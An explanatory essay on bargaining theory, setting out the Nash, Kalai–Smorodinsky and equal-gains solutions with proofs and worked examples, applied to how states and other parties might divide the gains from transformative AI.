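# Bargaining solutions for dividing the gains from transformative AI

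## The bargaining problem and the gains to be divided

Bargaining theory is the branch of game theory that studies how parties divide what they can gain by agreeing. It goes back to *The Bargaining Problem*, a short article in which the mathematician John Nash (1950) considered two individuals with "the opportunity to collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way". His examples were a single seller facing a single buyer, trade between two states, and wage talks between an employer and a union. Economists have since proposed many rules for what the parties should agree to, and proved exactly which general requirements each rule meets.

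Transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution, could produce very large gains of this kind. In their introduction to *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek say they asked economists to take such a technology as given and work out the consequences for their own fields. Nobody has settled who should get the gains. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) expect them to go to a very small part of the world's population by default, because few countries are ready to adopt the most advanced systems. It is an open question whether a rule from bargaining theory could supply a better division that the parties would accept.

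### The parts of a bargaining problem

In the lecture notes *The Two Person Bargaining Problem*, Narahari (2012) gives three features of a bargaining situation. The parties could reach an agreement that benefits them all, they want different agreements, and nobody can impose an agreement on a party that refuses it. A party here is anyone or anything with a claim to a share, such as a state, a firm, a person, or even a moral view treated as if it could bargain.

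The theory compares agreements using a number for how much each party values each outcome, called the party's utility. A party's preferences between gambles determine these numbers. Suppose a man prefers a Cadillac to a Buick, and a Buick to no car. We can set his utility at 0 for no car and 1 for the Cadillac. If he finds a Buick for certain exactly as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of the Cadillac and a 30% chance of no car, his utility for the Buick is 0.7. Nash showed that a few assumptions about consistent preference are enough for such numbers to exist, and that the utility of any gamble is then the average of the utilities of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

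The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, however. Multiplying all of a party's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change the preferences they represent. So a party with a utility of 3 is not necessarily better off than another party with a utility of 2.

The feasible set contains every combination of utilities that the parties could reach by agreement, including agreements to leave the matter to chance. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the example of a couple who cannot choose between the park and the cinema and who could agree to toss a coin. Because such lotteries are always available, the set is convex, meaning that every point on the straight line between two feasible points is also feasible.

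The disagreement point is the pair of utilities the parties get if they reach no agreement. Kıbrıs stresses that any one party can bring about this outcome alone, while every other point needs everyone's consent. In his main example, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate over the tariff the candidate will charge during accession. If they fail, the old tariff stays and the candidate does not join.

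Narahari's notes give a simple example, with the first party's utility on the horizontal axis and the second party's on the vertical axis. The feasible set is a triangle with corners at (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 1), and the disagreement point is (1, 1). An outcome is efficient when no other feasible outcome is better for one party and worse for none. Both parties prefer (1.5, 1.5) to disagreement, but it is inefficient because (2, 2) is also feasible and better for both. The efficient outcomes are the points on the edge from (4, 0) to (0, 4). The second party would refuse (4, 0), since it gets 1 without an agreement. The efficient outcomes that leave neither party worse off than disagreement run from (3, 1) to (1, 3).

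The surplus is the parties' total gain from agreeing, measured from the disagreement point. If the numbers in the triangle stood for money, the surplus would be 2, because an agreement yields 4 in total and disagreement yields 1 to each of the two parties.

A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one outcome for every feasible set and disagreement point, not just for this triangle. It is easier to justify a particular split than to defend a rule that must give acceptable answers in every case. Theorists therefore argue about axioms, the general requirements that a solution should meet. Steinerberger (2026), in *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem*, lists three that few people dispute: the outcome should be efficient; swapping the parties' labels should swap their shares and change nothing else; and rescaling one party's utility should rescale the answer in the same way. In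 the triangle, the first two are enough to pick (2, 2), because the problem is symmetric. For asymmetric problems, the three together still allow many solutions, and theorists have long disagreed about what to add.

Nash meant his bargaining solution as a prediction of what rational bargainers would agree on, assuming that they were equally skilled and knew each other's preferences fully. Others, as Kıbrıs explains, read a solution as a prescription, like an arbitrator's recommendation. Anyone looking for a fair division of AI's gains wants a prescription, but it is of limited use if powerful parties would reject it.

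By design, the method also treats two negotiations with the same feasible set and the same disagreement point as the same problem, however much they differ otherwise. Kıbrıs notes that critics have objected to this. It is a serious omission for AI, because who built a system, who took the risks and whose writing trained it can affect the answer only by changing what the parties could get with or without a deal.

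### Resources, and influence over an AI's goals

Resources are one of two quite different things that could be divided. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a summary of a report from the research organisation GovAI, Clare, Manning and Dennis sort what states and companies could share into three groups: the inputs for developing AI, such as computing power, skilled people and data; access to finished systems; and financial proceeds, such as profits or dividends from company shares. The parties want different items on this list. A country that wants to build its own AI needs computing power and expertise, so money may not satisfy it, while a country mainly interested in growth may be content with cheap access to finished systems. A leading state might offer access to win allies, or on condition that the recipients adopt common safety standards.

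More distant gains include resources that nobody owns yet. Fin Moorhouse's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (Forethought, 2026) discusses fractional titles to stars and permits to capture part of the Sun's energy.

The obvious parties are the states and firms that hold these resources or expect to, but many others also have a claim. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable? (2025)* lists workers, users, people whose data and writing went into the systems, public research, suppliers of computing power and energy, and affected communities in many countries. It also warns against assuming that the country that hosts or taxes a leading AI firm has the only legitimate claim on its profits. Bargaining theory can't settle who has a claim, because it starts from a given list of parties.

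The other thing to divide is influence over the goals an AI pursues. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) lists income distribution and decision-making power as separate challenges. The distinction is useful because a person could receive a generous share of AI's profits but have no say in what the systems do.

Bargaining is needed largely because people disagree about what AI should do. *What Do People Actually Want From AI? (2026)* reports controversy over how human-like AI systems should be and what guardrails they should have. Nearly everyone wants truthfulness, but people mean different things by it. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem (2026)* argues more generally that the more people one includes, the less their preferences have in common, until there are effectively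 no values that all of them share. Someone then has to decide how much each party's values count.

On this side the parties are users, citizens, affected groups, governments and the developers themselves, and their positions are very unequal. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People (2026)* models an AI system as a function that takes in stakeholders' stated preferences and selects an output, much as a voting rule selects a candidate. In its example, several groups have views on how a chatbot should advise school students about university courses. The model leaves the company that controls the system out of the list of stakeholders, because the company ultimately chooses the function. Most of the other parties can state a preference but lack the veto that Narahari's third mark of a bargaining situation requires.

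States could also bargain over goals. The forum post *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* summarises Moorhouse's paper, and one of its readers suggested that the United States and China build a single "consensus" AI together instead of dividing resources.

The mathematics is the same for resources and influence because it uses only the parties' utilities, but influence is harder to split in practice. Two powers can divide a stock of resources in any proportion, but a single AI can take only one course of action in each decision. To share influence over it, they would have to give each party control over different issues, settle some questions by lot, or write a compromise goal. A side payment, which is a transfer made to get another party to accept an outcome, can partly make up for this difficulty, but only if the party that gives up influence cares enough about what it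 receives.

### Why parties want a rule

Even if every party prefers a deal to no deal, they may need a theory to reach one, because they usually have many such deals to choose from.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a small game. Two players must settle on the same one of two options, and if they fail to match, both get nothing. The first option pays them 4 and 1; the second pays 2 each. The first has the larger total, 5 against 4, while the second gives more to the worse-off player. Tossing a coin between the two gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average, and the product of those gains is 4.5, more than the 4 from either option alone. A defensible principle supports each of these three outcomes, so two reasonable players who both want to be fair can still end up with nothing.

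Stastny and colleagues then tested learning agents on problems of this sort by training them separately and pairing them afterwards. Agents trained on the same principle of fairness did slightly worse than agents that had learned together. Agents trained on different principles did much worse, even though each would have gained from either agreement. The researchers also built agents that could switch principles when they met resistance. In the simple matching game, these failed to coordinate only when the two agents had no acceptable principle in common. The disadvantage was that an agent willing to follow either of two principles ended up following whichever one a stubborn partner insisted on.

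These were simple programs that knew each other's payoffs, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how governments would behave. But the incentive to be stubborn applies more widely, and it gives parties a reason to agree on a rule early, preferably before they can tell whom it will favour. Once they can tell, they are likely to argue about the rule as they would have about the shares.

Deals can also fail because nobody proposes a good one. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had a language model play three representatives, each told to do its best for its own group. One requested a plan, another chose the single offer, and all three had to approve it. Two of the four possible plans would have helped every group, yet only 6 of 60 games ended in such a deal. When the proposer also saw how many groups gained under each plan, the figure rose to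 31 of 60. The voters approved every offer that helped all three groups, so the obstacle was the choice of offer. A fairness rule would have helped mainly by directing the proposer to the plans that all three could accept.

### A running example: two powers and a race

Suppose that two powers, A and B, each hold 10 units of resources. Without a deal, they race to develop transformative AI, and the winner ends up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. Both powers agree that A has an 80% chance of winning. With a deal, assumed for now to be binding, they divide 10,000 units. This example is adapted from one by Forethought in which the odds were even.

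Each power's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so every tenfold increase adds 1 to utility, whether from 10 units to 100 or from 1,000 to 10,000. Winning the race therefore has a utility of 4 and losing it a utility of 0. A's expected utility from the race is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.2, and B's is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.8, so the disagreement point is (3.2, 0.8).

These numbers are easier to judge when converted back into resources. A would find the race as good as a guaranteed 1,585 units, since 10 to the power 3.2 is about 1,585. B would find it as good as a guaranteed 6.3 units, which is less than the 10 units each holds today, so B is worse off facing the race than it is now. Today's holdings don't enter the calculation because the alternative to a deal is the race, not the status quo.

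The two powers need just over 1,591 of the 10,000 units between them to accept a deal. That leaves a surplus of about 8,409 units, measured in resources.

That surplus comes entirely from removing risk, since a deal produces no more than the race would. With logarithmic utility, a guaranteed split of 8,000 and 2,000 units gives each power almost exactly what the race would give it on average, yet A's utility rises from 3.2 to 3.9 and B's from 0.8 to 3.3. If both powers instead valued resources linearly, so that a second thousand units was worth as much as the first, the race would be worth 0.8 × 10,000 + 0.2 × 1 = 8,000.2 units to A and 0.2 × 10,000 + 0.8 × 1 = 2,000.8 to B. Together that makes 10,001, one more than a deal has to offer, so there would be no surplus to divide.

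The surplus can be large even if only one power is cautious. If A valued resources linearly and only B had logarithmic utility, A would demand a little over 8,000 units and B would settle for anything above 6.3, leaving a surplus of about 1,993. A would in effect be selling B insurance. The size of the surplus therefore depends heavily on how governments feel about losing such a race. Logarithmic utility is an assumption about those feelings, chosen partly because it makes the calculations easy.

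With the logarithm in place, the range of possible deals is very wide:

| Outcome | A's utility | B's utility | A's gain over no deal | B's gain over no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal (race) | 3.20 | 0.80 | – | – |
| A gets 1,585, B gets 8,415 | 3.20 | 3.93 | 0 | 3.13 |
| A gets 5,000, B gets 5,000 | 3.70 | 3.70 | 0.50 | 2.90 |
| A gets 8,000, B gets 2,000 | 3.90 | 3.30 | 0.70 | 2.50 |
| A gets 9,993.7, B gets 6.3 | 4.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

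Both powers would rather accept any division strictly between the first and last deals in the table than race. Efficiency rules out only deals that leave some of the 10,000 units unused, so it is no reason for A and B to choose the even split over 8,000 and 2,000, or over a deal that leaves B with 7.

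## The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions

In the race between A and B, almost any division of the 10,000 units was an acceptable deal. The two best-known bargaining solutions each narrow that range to a single division. The Nash solution maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the efficient outcome that gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Both satisfy the three axioms that few people dispute, so the choice between them depends mostly on a fourth.

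### Nash's axioms and the product rule

Nash's first three axioms are efficiency, symmetry and independence of the scale of utility, and these are undisputed. His fourth, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that if a rule picks an outcome from a feasible set, it still picks that outcome when some of the others become unavailable.

Only one rule for two parties meets all four. If the disagreement point is (d₁, d₂), it picks the feasible outcome (u₁, u₂) with the largest value of

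(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

looking only at outcomes that leave neither party below its disagreement utility.

Nash illustrated the formula with two people, Bill and Jack, who can swap goods but have no money. In the best trade, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, which are worth 8 to Bill and 9 to Jack. Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife, which are worth 4 to Jack and 20 to Bill. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Jack also gave up his hat, Bill's gain would rise to 14 and Jack's would fall to 3, for a product of 42.

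The 12 and the 5 are on unrelated scales, but this does not affect the choice of trade. Doubling all of Bill's utilities would double the product for every possible trade, so the same trade would still have the largest product.

The solution changes if the two men can also pay each other money. Suppose the numbers are dollar values and both men value money linearly. The total gain is largest, at $18, when Jack gets only the book and Bill gets the pen, the toy and the knife. That trade alone would leave Jack no better off, so Bill pays him $9 and each man ends up $9 ahead. Any two parties that can make side payments and value money linearly likewise each get their disagreement payoff plus half the surplus. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the same result, because each party's largest possible gain is the whole surplus. Two firms splitting profits that don't much mind risk therefore have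 no reason to argue about which rule to use.

### Why the four axioms leave only one rule

For any bargaining problem, the proof starts with the outcome that has the largest product of gains. The third axiom allows us to rescale the two parties' utilities so that disagreement is at (0, 0) and this outcome is at (1, 1).

On the new scales, no feasible outcome has a total above 2. Suppose (1.8, 0.4) were feasible. Because the feasible set is convex, the point a tenth of the way there from (1, 1), which is (1.08, 0.94), would be feasible too. Its product is about 1.015, but the largest feasible product is 1, so (1.8, 0.4) can't be feasible. The same argument rules out any other point with a total above 2, if the step towards it is small enough.

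The next step is to enclose the feasible set in a large rectangle that is symmetric about the diagonal where the utilities are equal and has one side along the line where they add up to 2. If this whole rectangle were feasible, symmetry would require the utilities to be equal and efficiency would require them to add up to 2, so any rule that meets the axioms would pick (1, 1).

Finally, we remove every point in the rectangle that was not in the original feasible set. The point (1, 1) remains, so by independence of irrelevant alternatives the rule must still pick it. On the original scales, this point is the outcome with the largest product.

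On the new scales, (1, 1) gives both parties the same gain and also has the largest total, so Narahari describes the Nash solution as a natural synthesis of two principles, equal gains and the greatest good. But the scales on which these principles agree come from the bargaining problem itself and don't measure how much either party's welfare matters.

### Bargaining weights

Symmetry treats the parties as equals, and Nash justified it as an assumption of equal bargaining skill. It is harder to defend as a principle of fairness, because it gives a country of half a million people the same standing as a country of a billion. It also makes the answer depend on who counts as one party. Suppose two countries share a sum of money that they value linearly, and get nothing without unanimous agreement. The Nash solution gives each a half. If one of them managed to negotiate as two parties, each of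 the three parties would get a third, and that country could raise its share to two thirds.

Theorists deal with this by dropping symmetry and adding bargaining weights. The weighted Nash solution maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^w × (u₂ − d₂)^(1−w),

where w is a number between 0 and 1. If two parties with linear utility divide $100 and get nothing without a deal, a weight of 0.6 gives the first party $60.

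In *Risk Sensitivity, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and Continuity of Bargaining Solutions*, de Koster, Peters and colleagues (1983) dropped Nash's symmetry axiom, kept his other three, and required that no party do worse than it would under disagreement. They showed that the only rules meeting these conditions are the weighted Nash solutions and two extreme rules, in each of which one party takes as much as it can without pushing the other below its disagreement payoff. The axioms don't determine the weights, so the parties would have to argue for those on other grounds, such as population or contribution.

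### Support from alternating offers

Patience is one possible source of bargaining weights. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) analysed two players who take turns proposing how to divide a pie. The other player either accepts the proposal or makes a counter-offer in the next round. A slice received one round later is worth only a fraction of the same slice today.

Suppose this fraction is 0.9 for both players, and call the proposer's share x. A player who refuses today's offer becomes the proposer tomorrow and can keep x then, which is worth 0.9x today. Today's proposer must therefore offer 0.9x and has no reason to offer more. The two shares add to 1, so x + 0.9x = 1 and x is about 0.526. The first player proposes to keep 52.6% and the second accepts immediately. If the fractions are d₁ and d₂, the first proposer gets (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂). This is the only outcome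 in which neither player relies on a threat it would not carry out.

The advantage of going first disappears as the rounds get shorter, and the split then depends only on the players' patience. Two equally patient players each get half. A player who loses about 5% of the value per round gets roughly two thirds against one who loses 10%.

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) connected this game to Nash's axioms in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*. They studied one version with impatient players and another in which talks might break down between rounds. In both, the agreement approaches the Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible, if one uses the proper disagreement point. This is impressive support for the product rule, since neither player is trying to maximise a product or be fair.

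The support depends on the details of the game, though. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) describes a version in which each round of delay costs each player a fixed sum instead of a fraction of the pie. If the player with the lower cost goes first, that player gets the whole pie, however small the difference in costs. The paper also points out that very patient players dividing a dollar into whole cents could end up with any division.

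Kıbrıs lists games that lead to other rules, including a procedure designed by Moulin for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and a class of games by Miyagawa that covers many more. Alternating offers are a familiar way to haggle, so they're better evidence about real negotiations than a purpose-built procedure. But they're only evidence about what self-interested bargainers will accept. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein write that their theory has "only peripheral relevance" to what a just agreement is. A government may well get a better deal because it can wait longer, but that isn't a reason it deserves one.

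### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with a monotonicity axiom. A party's best feasible utility is the highest it could get without pushing the other party below its disagreement utility. The axiom requires that if the feasible set expands and one party's best feasible utility stays the same, the other party does not end up with less than before.

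With Nash's first three axioms, this again leaves exactly one rule for two parties. If the best feasible utilities are m₁ and m₂, the rule picks the efficient outcome at which

(u₁ − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂).

On a graph, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the point where a straight line from the disagreement point towards (m₁, m₂) leaves the feasible set. At (m₁, m₂), both parties would have their best feasible utility, but that point is usually not feasible itself.

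The proof resembles Nash's, but it starts from a smaller set instead of a larger one. If we rescale the utilities so that disagreement is at (0, 0) and each party's best feasible utility is 1, the formula picks a point with equal utilities, (k, k). The smaller set has corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (k, k) and (0, 1). It is symmetric, so any efficient and symmetric rule picks (k, k) from it. Expanding this set to the full feasible set doesn't change either party's best feasible utility, so by monotonicity neither party may get less than k. Since (k, k) is efficient, no other feasible outcome gives both parties at least k, and the rule must pick (k, k) again.

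No rule can satisfy all five axioms, because among rules that meet the first three, independence allows only the Nash solution and monotonicity allows only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* calls reconciling independence and monotonicity "a serious challenge".

### What happens when the gains grow

The practical difference shows up when the feasible set changes. In each of these problems, disagreement is at (0, 0), which is also a corner of the feasible set:

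| Other corners of the feasible set | Nash solution | Kalai–Smorodinsky solution |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75), (1, 0) | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.75, 0.75) |
| (0, 1), (1, 0.7), (1, 0) | (1, 0.7) | (0.77, 0.77) |
| (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75), (2, 0) | (1, 0.6) | (1.09, 0.55) |

The first problem is symmetric, and both rules pick the same point. The second keeps every outcome of the first and adds others, so that for any utility above zero the first party gets, the most the second party can get is higher than before. Yet under the Nash solution, the second party's utility falls from 0.75 to 0.7.

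This happens because the second party can now raise the first party's gain a lot by giving up a little. Moving from (0.77, 0.77) to (1, 0.7) raises the first party's gain by 30% and lowers the second party's by only 9%, so the product of their gains rises. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution still gives the parties equal gains, because the most each could get is still 1. Each receives 1/1.3, or about 0.77, so both benefit from the growth.

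This matters for AI because nobody knows how large the gains will be or what form they will take. Suppose two powers agree in advance to apply the Nash solution to whatever AI makes possible. The second power would lose from a breakthrough that turned the first problem into the second, even though the breakthrough expanded its own options. It would have a reason to obstruct the research, or to hide such a discovery of its own. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, it would have a small reason to help the research.

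However, this protection applies only when growth leaves the other party's best feasible utility unchanged. In the third problem, the first party can reach 2 instead of 1. The second party's utility under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution drops from 0.75 to 0.55, which is less than the 0.6 it gets under the Nash solution. Many advances in AI would presumably raise the best outcome available to whoever exploits them, so monotonicity protects the party that is behind less than it first appears to. Kıbrıs notes that no one loses from an expansion under Kalai's equal-gains solution, but that solution has to treat the parties' utilities as comparable.

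### The two solutions in the race between A and B

In the race, A could gain at most 0.80 over no deal and B at most 3.13. The two rules give:

| Solution | Units for A | Units for B | A's gain | B's gain | A's gain as a fraction of its largest | B's gain as a fraction of its largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 7,848 | 2,152 | 0.69 | 2.53 | 87% | 81% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 7,400 | 2,600 | 0.67 | 2.61 | 84% | 84% |

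The Nash solution gives A about 78% and B about 22%. At that division, moving another 100 units from B to A would raise A's gain by about 0.8% and lower B's by about 0.8%, so shifting the division either way would not increase the product of their gains, which the Nash solution maximizes. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 74% and B 26%.

The choice of rule matters much less here than the odds of winning. If each power had a 50% chance, the problem would be symmetric and both rules would give each power half. Raising A's chance to 80% adds 28 percentage points to its share under the Nash solution and 24 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, so the two rules then differ by only 4 points. Bargaining weights can matter more than the choice of rule. If B had three times A's weight, the weighted Nash solution would cut A's share from 78% to about 61%.

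The size of AI's gains matters very little. Suppose AI is worth 100 million units instead of the expected 10,000, with or without a deal. A's share rises to about 79% under the Nash solution and falls to about 73% under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and both powers are far better off in either case. Not knowing the size of the gains is therefore no obstacle in itself. The problems in the earlier examples arose because growth changed the terms on which one party's gain could be traded for the other's.

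### Should unavailable options count?

Nash defended independence of irrelevant alternatives by arguing that if two rational people agreed on the fairest outcome in a large set, they should also be willing to promise not to pursue certain other outcomes, which would leave them with a smaller set. Narahari adds that an arbitrator who ranks outcomes by any single measure of social gain automatically satisfies the axiom, since removing a lower-ranked outcome leaves the top one in place.

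The usual objection to the Nash solution is that it doesn't depend on outcomes nobody chooses, even though they can support a party's claim. Suppose the feasible set is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). Both solutions give (0.5, 1), which is half of each party's maximum. Then a limit, perhaps on the second party's computing power, caps that party's payoff at 1. The Nash solution stays at (0.5, 1), so the second party now gets its maximum while the first still gets half of its own. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to (⅔, ⅔), which is two-thirds of each party's maximum.

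The first party can reasonably say that the second party's prospects have shrunk, so its claim should shrink too. The second can reasonably answer that it was never going to get more than 1, so nothing relevant has changed. Steinerberger mentions some experimental evidence that people prefer something closer to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

A practical argument for using the Nash solution for AI is that it requires information only about the disagreement point and the feasible outcomes near the settlement. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution requires the parties to agree on the best outcome each could have had, even if that outcome is too lopsided for anyone to seriously propose. Estimates of a country's best possible future with transformative AI are guesses, and a country can gain by raising its own best case, as the growth examples showed.

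Steinerberger measured each party's outcome on a scale from 0 at disagreement to 1 at its best, and proved that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are never more than about 0.37 apart on the graph. The problem with the cap on the second party reaches this distance. Other rules often fall in between. For example, Raiffa's solution, which moves away from disagreement in tiny steps proportional to what each party could still gain, gives about (0.6, 0.8) in that problem. But the Perles–Maschler solution, derived from an axiom about adding problems together, can end up far from both.

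### The penalty for caution

Both rules favour the less risk-averse party. Narahari's notes include an example in which two people divide 30 million rupees and get nothing if they fail to agree. If both value money linearly, the Nash solution gives them 15 million each. If the second person is risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of the money, the Nash solution gives the first person 20 million and the second 10 million. The Kalai–Smorodinsky split is slightly closer to equal, at about 18.5 million and 11.5 million.

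Kıbrıs credits Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler with proving the general result that, under both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, a party benefits when its opponent becomes more risk-averse. Shalev (1997) states the result for Nash's solution on the condition that the outcomes under negotiation are riskless. De Koster and colleagues showed that any efficient rule must penalize risk aversion in this way if it ignores the scale of utility, satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives and leaves nobody worse off than under disagreement. They found a rule without the penalty by giving up independence, but they built it as a counterexample, and nobody is likely to propose it as a fair division rule.

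The effect is severe in the race. Suppose A becomes risk-neutral, valuing its units linearly, while B keeps its logarithmic utility and each power's chance of winning stays the same. A's share rises from 78% to 96% under the Nash solution and from 74% to 95% under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Part of the increase comes from the disagreement point, since A now finds the race as good as 8,000 guaranteed units.

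The more risk-averse party will plausibly get a smaller share, because a party that fears a breakdown will concede more to avoid one. But this is an unattractive rule for deciding how the gains should be divided. Poor countries and poor people often have more reason to fear a loss, so a rule that gives less to cautious parties will tend to favour those who can safely take risks.

The Nash solution also rewards bluffing. Kıbrıs describes a result by Crawford and Varian that each party does best to report the least cautious utility function consistent with how it ranks the possible shares. When the parties are dividing a single good, both do this and they split it equally. Bluffing would do more harm in the race between A and B, where the whole surplus came from the two powers' dislike of risk. If both claimed not to mind risk, an arbitrator who believed them would conclude that no deal was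 worthwhile.

Honest mistakes in measuring utility can also shift the result. Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, point out that a linear change of scale doesn't affect the outcome under either rule, but other distortions can. These could come from exaggerated reports or from AI models that learn people's preferences from comparisons. In their example, two parties choose a point between 0 and 1. One wants 0, the other wants 1, and each one's cost is the square of its distance from the point it wants. Both rules pick the midpoint. Squaring the first party's cost again doesn't change how it ranks the points, but it moves the Nash solution to about 0.60 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to about 0.62, further from what that party wants.

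Kıbrıs reports a theorem by Shapley that, with two parties and a continuous range of outcomes, the only rules that depend solely on the parties' rankings are dictatorship by one party and permanent disagreement. Gupta and colleagues avoid this result by also using the direction in which each party would like to move the decision and how far the decision is from that party's favourite. Their method therefore needs a meaningful way to measure distances between decisions, which is easy to find for a share portfolio, one of their test cases, and much harder to find for a choice between constitutions for an AI.

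### Blindness to need

Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, observes that both rules treat utilities as "meaningless numbers", in the sense that they can't be compared between parties. This follows from the third axiom, and it means neither rule can depend on who needs the gains more.

A country's population can have no effect on its share under either rule. Suppose B is a country of n people who share its resources equally, and its government adds up the logarithm of each person's share. With x units in total, B's utility is n × log(x/n), which equals n × log(x) − n × log(n). This is log(x) multiplied by one constant and reduced by another, so both rules give the same division whether B has a million people or a billion, and each person in the larger population gets a thousandth as much.

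This blindness has an advantage when sovereign states negotiate, because they can settle without first agreeing on whose suffering counts for more, which they could argue about endlessly. Unequal bargaining weights could bring population back into the calculation, but the parties would have to choose those weights for their own moral reasons, since the axioms don't determine them. Neither rule supports the view that AI's gains should go first to those who need them most.

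### Three or more parties

The Nash solution extends easily to any number of parties by maximizing the product of all their gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution extends too, but with more than two parties it can leave some gains unclaimed.

Suppose A and B are competing to host an AI research centre, and a third country, C, will benefit equally wherever it goes. The host gets a utility of 1, the other competitor gets 0, C gets 1, and without an agreement everyone gets 0. The Nash solution is for A and B to draw lots, which gives expected utilities of 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 1 for C. But each country's largest possible gain is 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution requires equal gains, which limits C to 0.5. The countries would have to throw away half of C's benefit, although this helps nobody. If they couldn't do this, the only outcome with equal gains would be disagreement.

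The obvious repair, letting C keep its full benefit whenever that takes nothing from the others, conflicts with monotonicity. Suppose the countries discover another option, two smaller centres that serve A and B fully and leave C with nothing. Each of the three options now benefits two countries fully and excludes the third, so the problem is symmetric, and an efficient and symmetric rule must give each country ⅔. C's benefit has dropped from 1 to ⅔ because the feasible set expanded, although no country's largest possible gain has changed.

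Any efficient rule must give C its full benefit before the new option appears, so no rule for three parties can be efficient, symmetric and monotonic in every case. The theorem that supports the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution therefore does not extend to a negotiation among many states and firms, although Nash's theorem does.

### A test involving lotteries

Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, objects that both rules make a group choose irrationally. If an arbitrator must give one indivisible item to one of two people, both rules recommend tossing a coin. But under the standard theory of rational choice, the value of a gamble is the average of the values of its possible results, so it can't be higher than both of them. An arbitrator who strictly prefers the coin toss to giving the item to either person therefore violates the same theory used to define the parties' utilities.

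Peitler turns this into an axiom: if an outcome is best when lotteries are unavailable, it should still be among the best when they become available. The versions of the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions that cover problems without lotteries both violate this axiom. Peitler's alternative maximizes the sum of the parties' gains, each measured as a fraction of that party's largest possible gain. In the race, this gives A about 80%. In the second growth example it picks (1, 0.7), so, like the Nash solution, it violates monotonicity.

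One can reply that the coin toss is fairer because it gives both people a chance. Peitler answers that people may value a public coin toss for itself, or want protection against a biased arbitrator, but that apart from these reasons there is little to recommend a secret toss. In other words, if being treated evenly matters to the parties, their utilities should already include it.

The objection has no force in the race between A and B, because they can divide the units in any proportion and, since both dislike risk, lotteries add nothing to what they can achieve. It matters more for influence over a single AI system, which is hard to split. Suppose the utilities are (1, 0.1) if A controls the system, (0.05, 1) if B does, and (0, 0) without a deal. Peitler's rule gives A control for certain, because total utility is then 1.1 instead of 1.05. The Nash solution is a lottery that gives A a 53%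 chance of control, which raises B's expected utility from 0.1 to 0.52. An arbitrator with authority over both powers could perhaps defend giving A control as the rational choice. But B has a veto, and it's hard to see why it would agree in advance to a rule that could leave it with so little because of such a small difference in total utility.

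## Equal gains, the largest total, and comparing utilities

Neither the Nash solution nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can favour the party that needs AI's gains more, because neither compares one party's utility with another's. Two familiar ideas of fairness do require that comparison. One is that everyone should gain equally, and the other is that the gains should go where they do the most good in total.

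### The equal-gains solution

Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, turned the idea of equal gains into a bargaining solution. If the disagreement point is (d₁, d₂), the equal-gains solution is (d₁ + g, d₂ + g), where g is the largest number for which that outcome is feasible.

Kıbrıs shows that this is the only rule that meets four axioms. The first is symmetry. The second is weak efficiency, which rules out an outcome only if another feasible outcome is better for every party. The third requires that adding a constant to a party's utilities adds the same constant to its result. The fourth, strong monotonicity, requires that no party ends up with less when the feasible set expands and the disagreement point stays fixed.

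The proof for two parties is short. With the disagreement point at (0, 0), the equal-gains outcome is some point (g, g). If the parties can always throw utility away, the square with corners (0, 0), (g, 0), (g, g) and (0, g) lies inside the feasible set. The square is symmetric, so any rule that meets the axioms picks (g, g) from it. Under the axioms, expanding the square to the full feasible set cannot hurt either party, so both still get at least g. If (g, g) is efficient, it is the only feasible outcome that gives both parties at least g, so the rule must pick it. The case where (g, g) is not efficient takes a small extra step.

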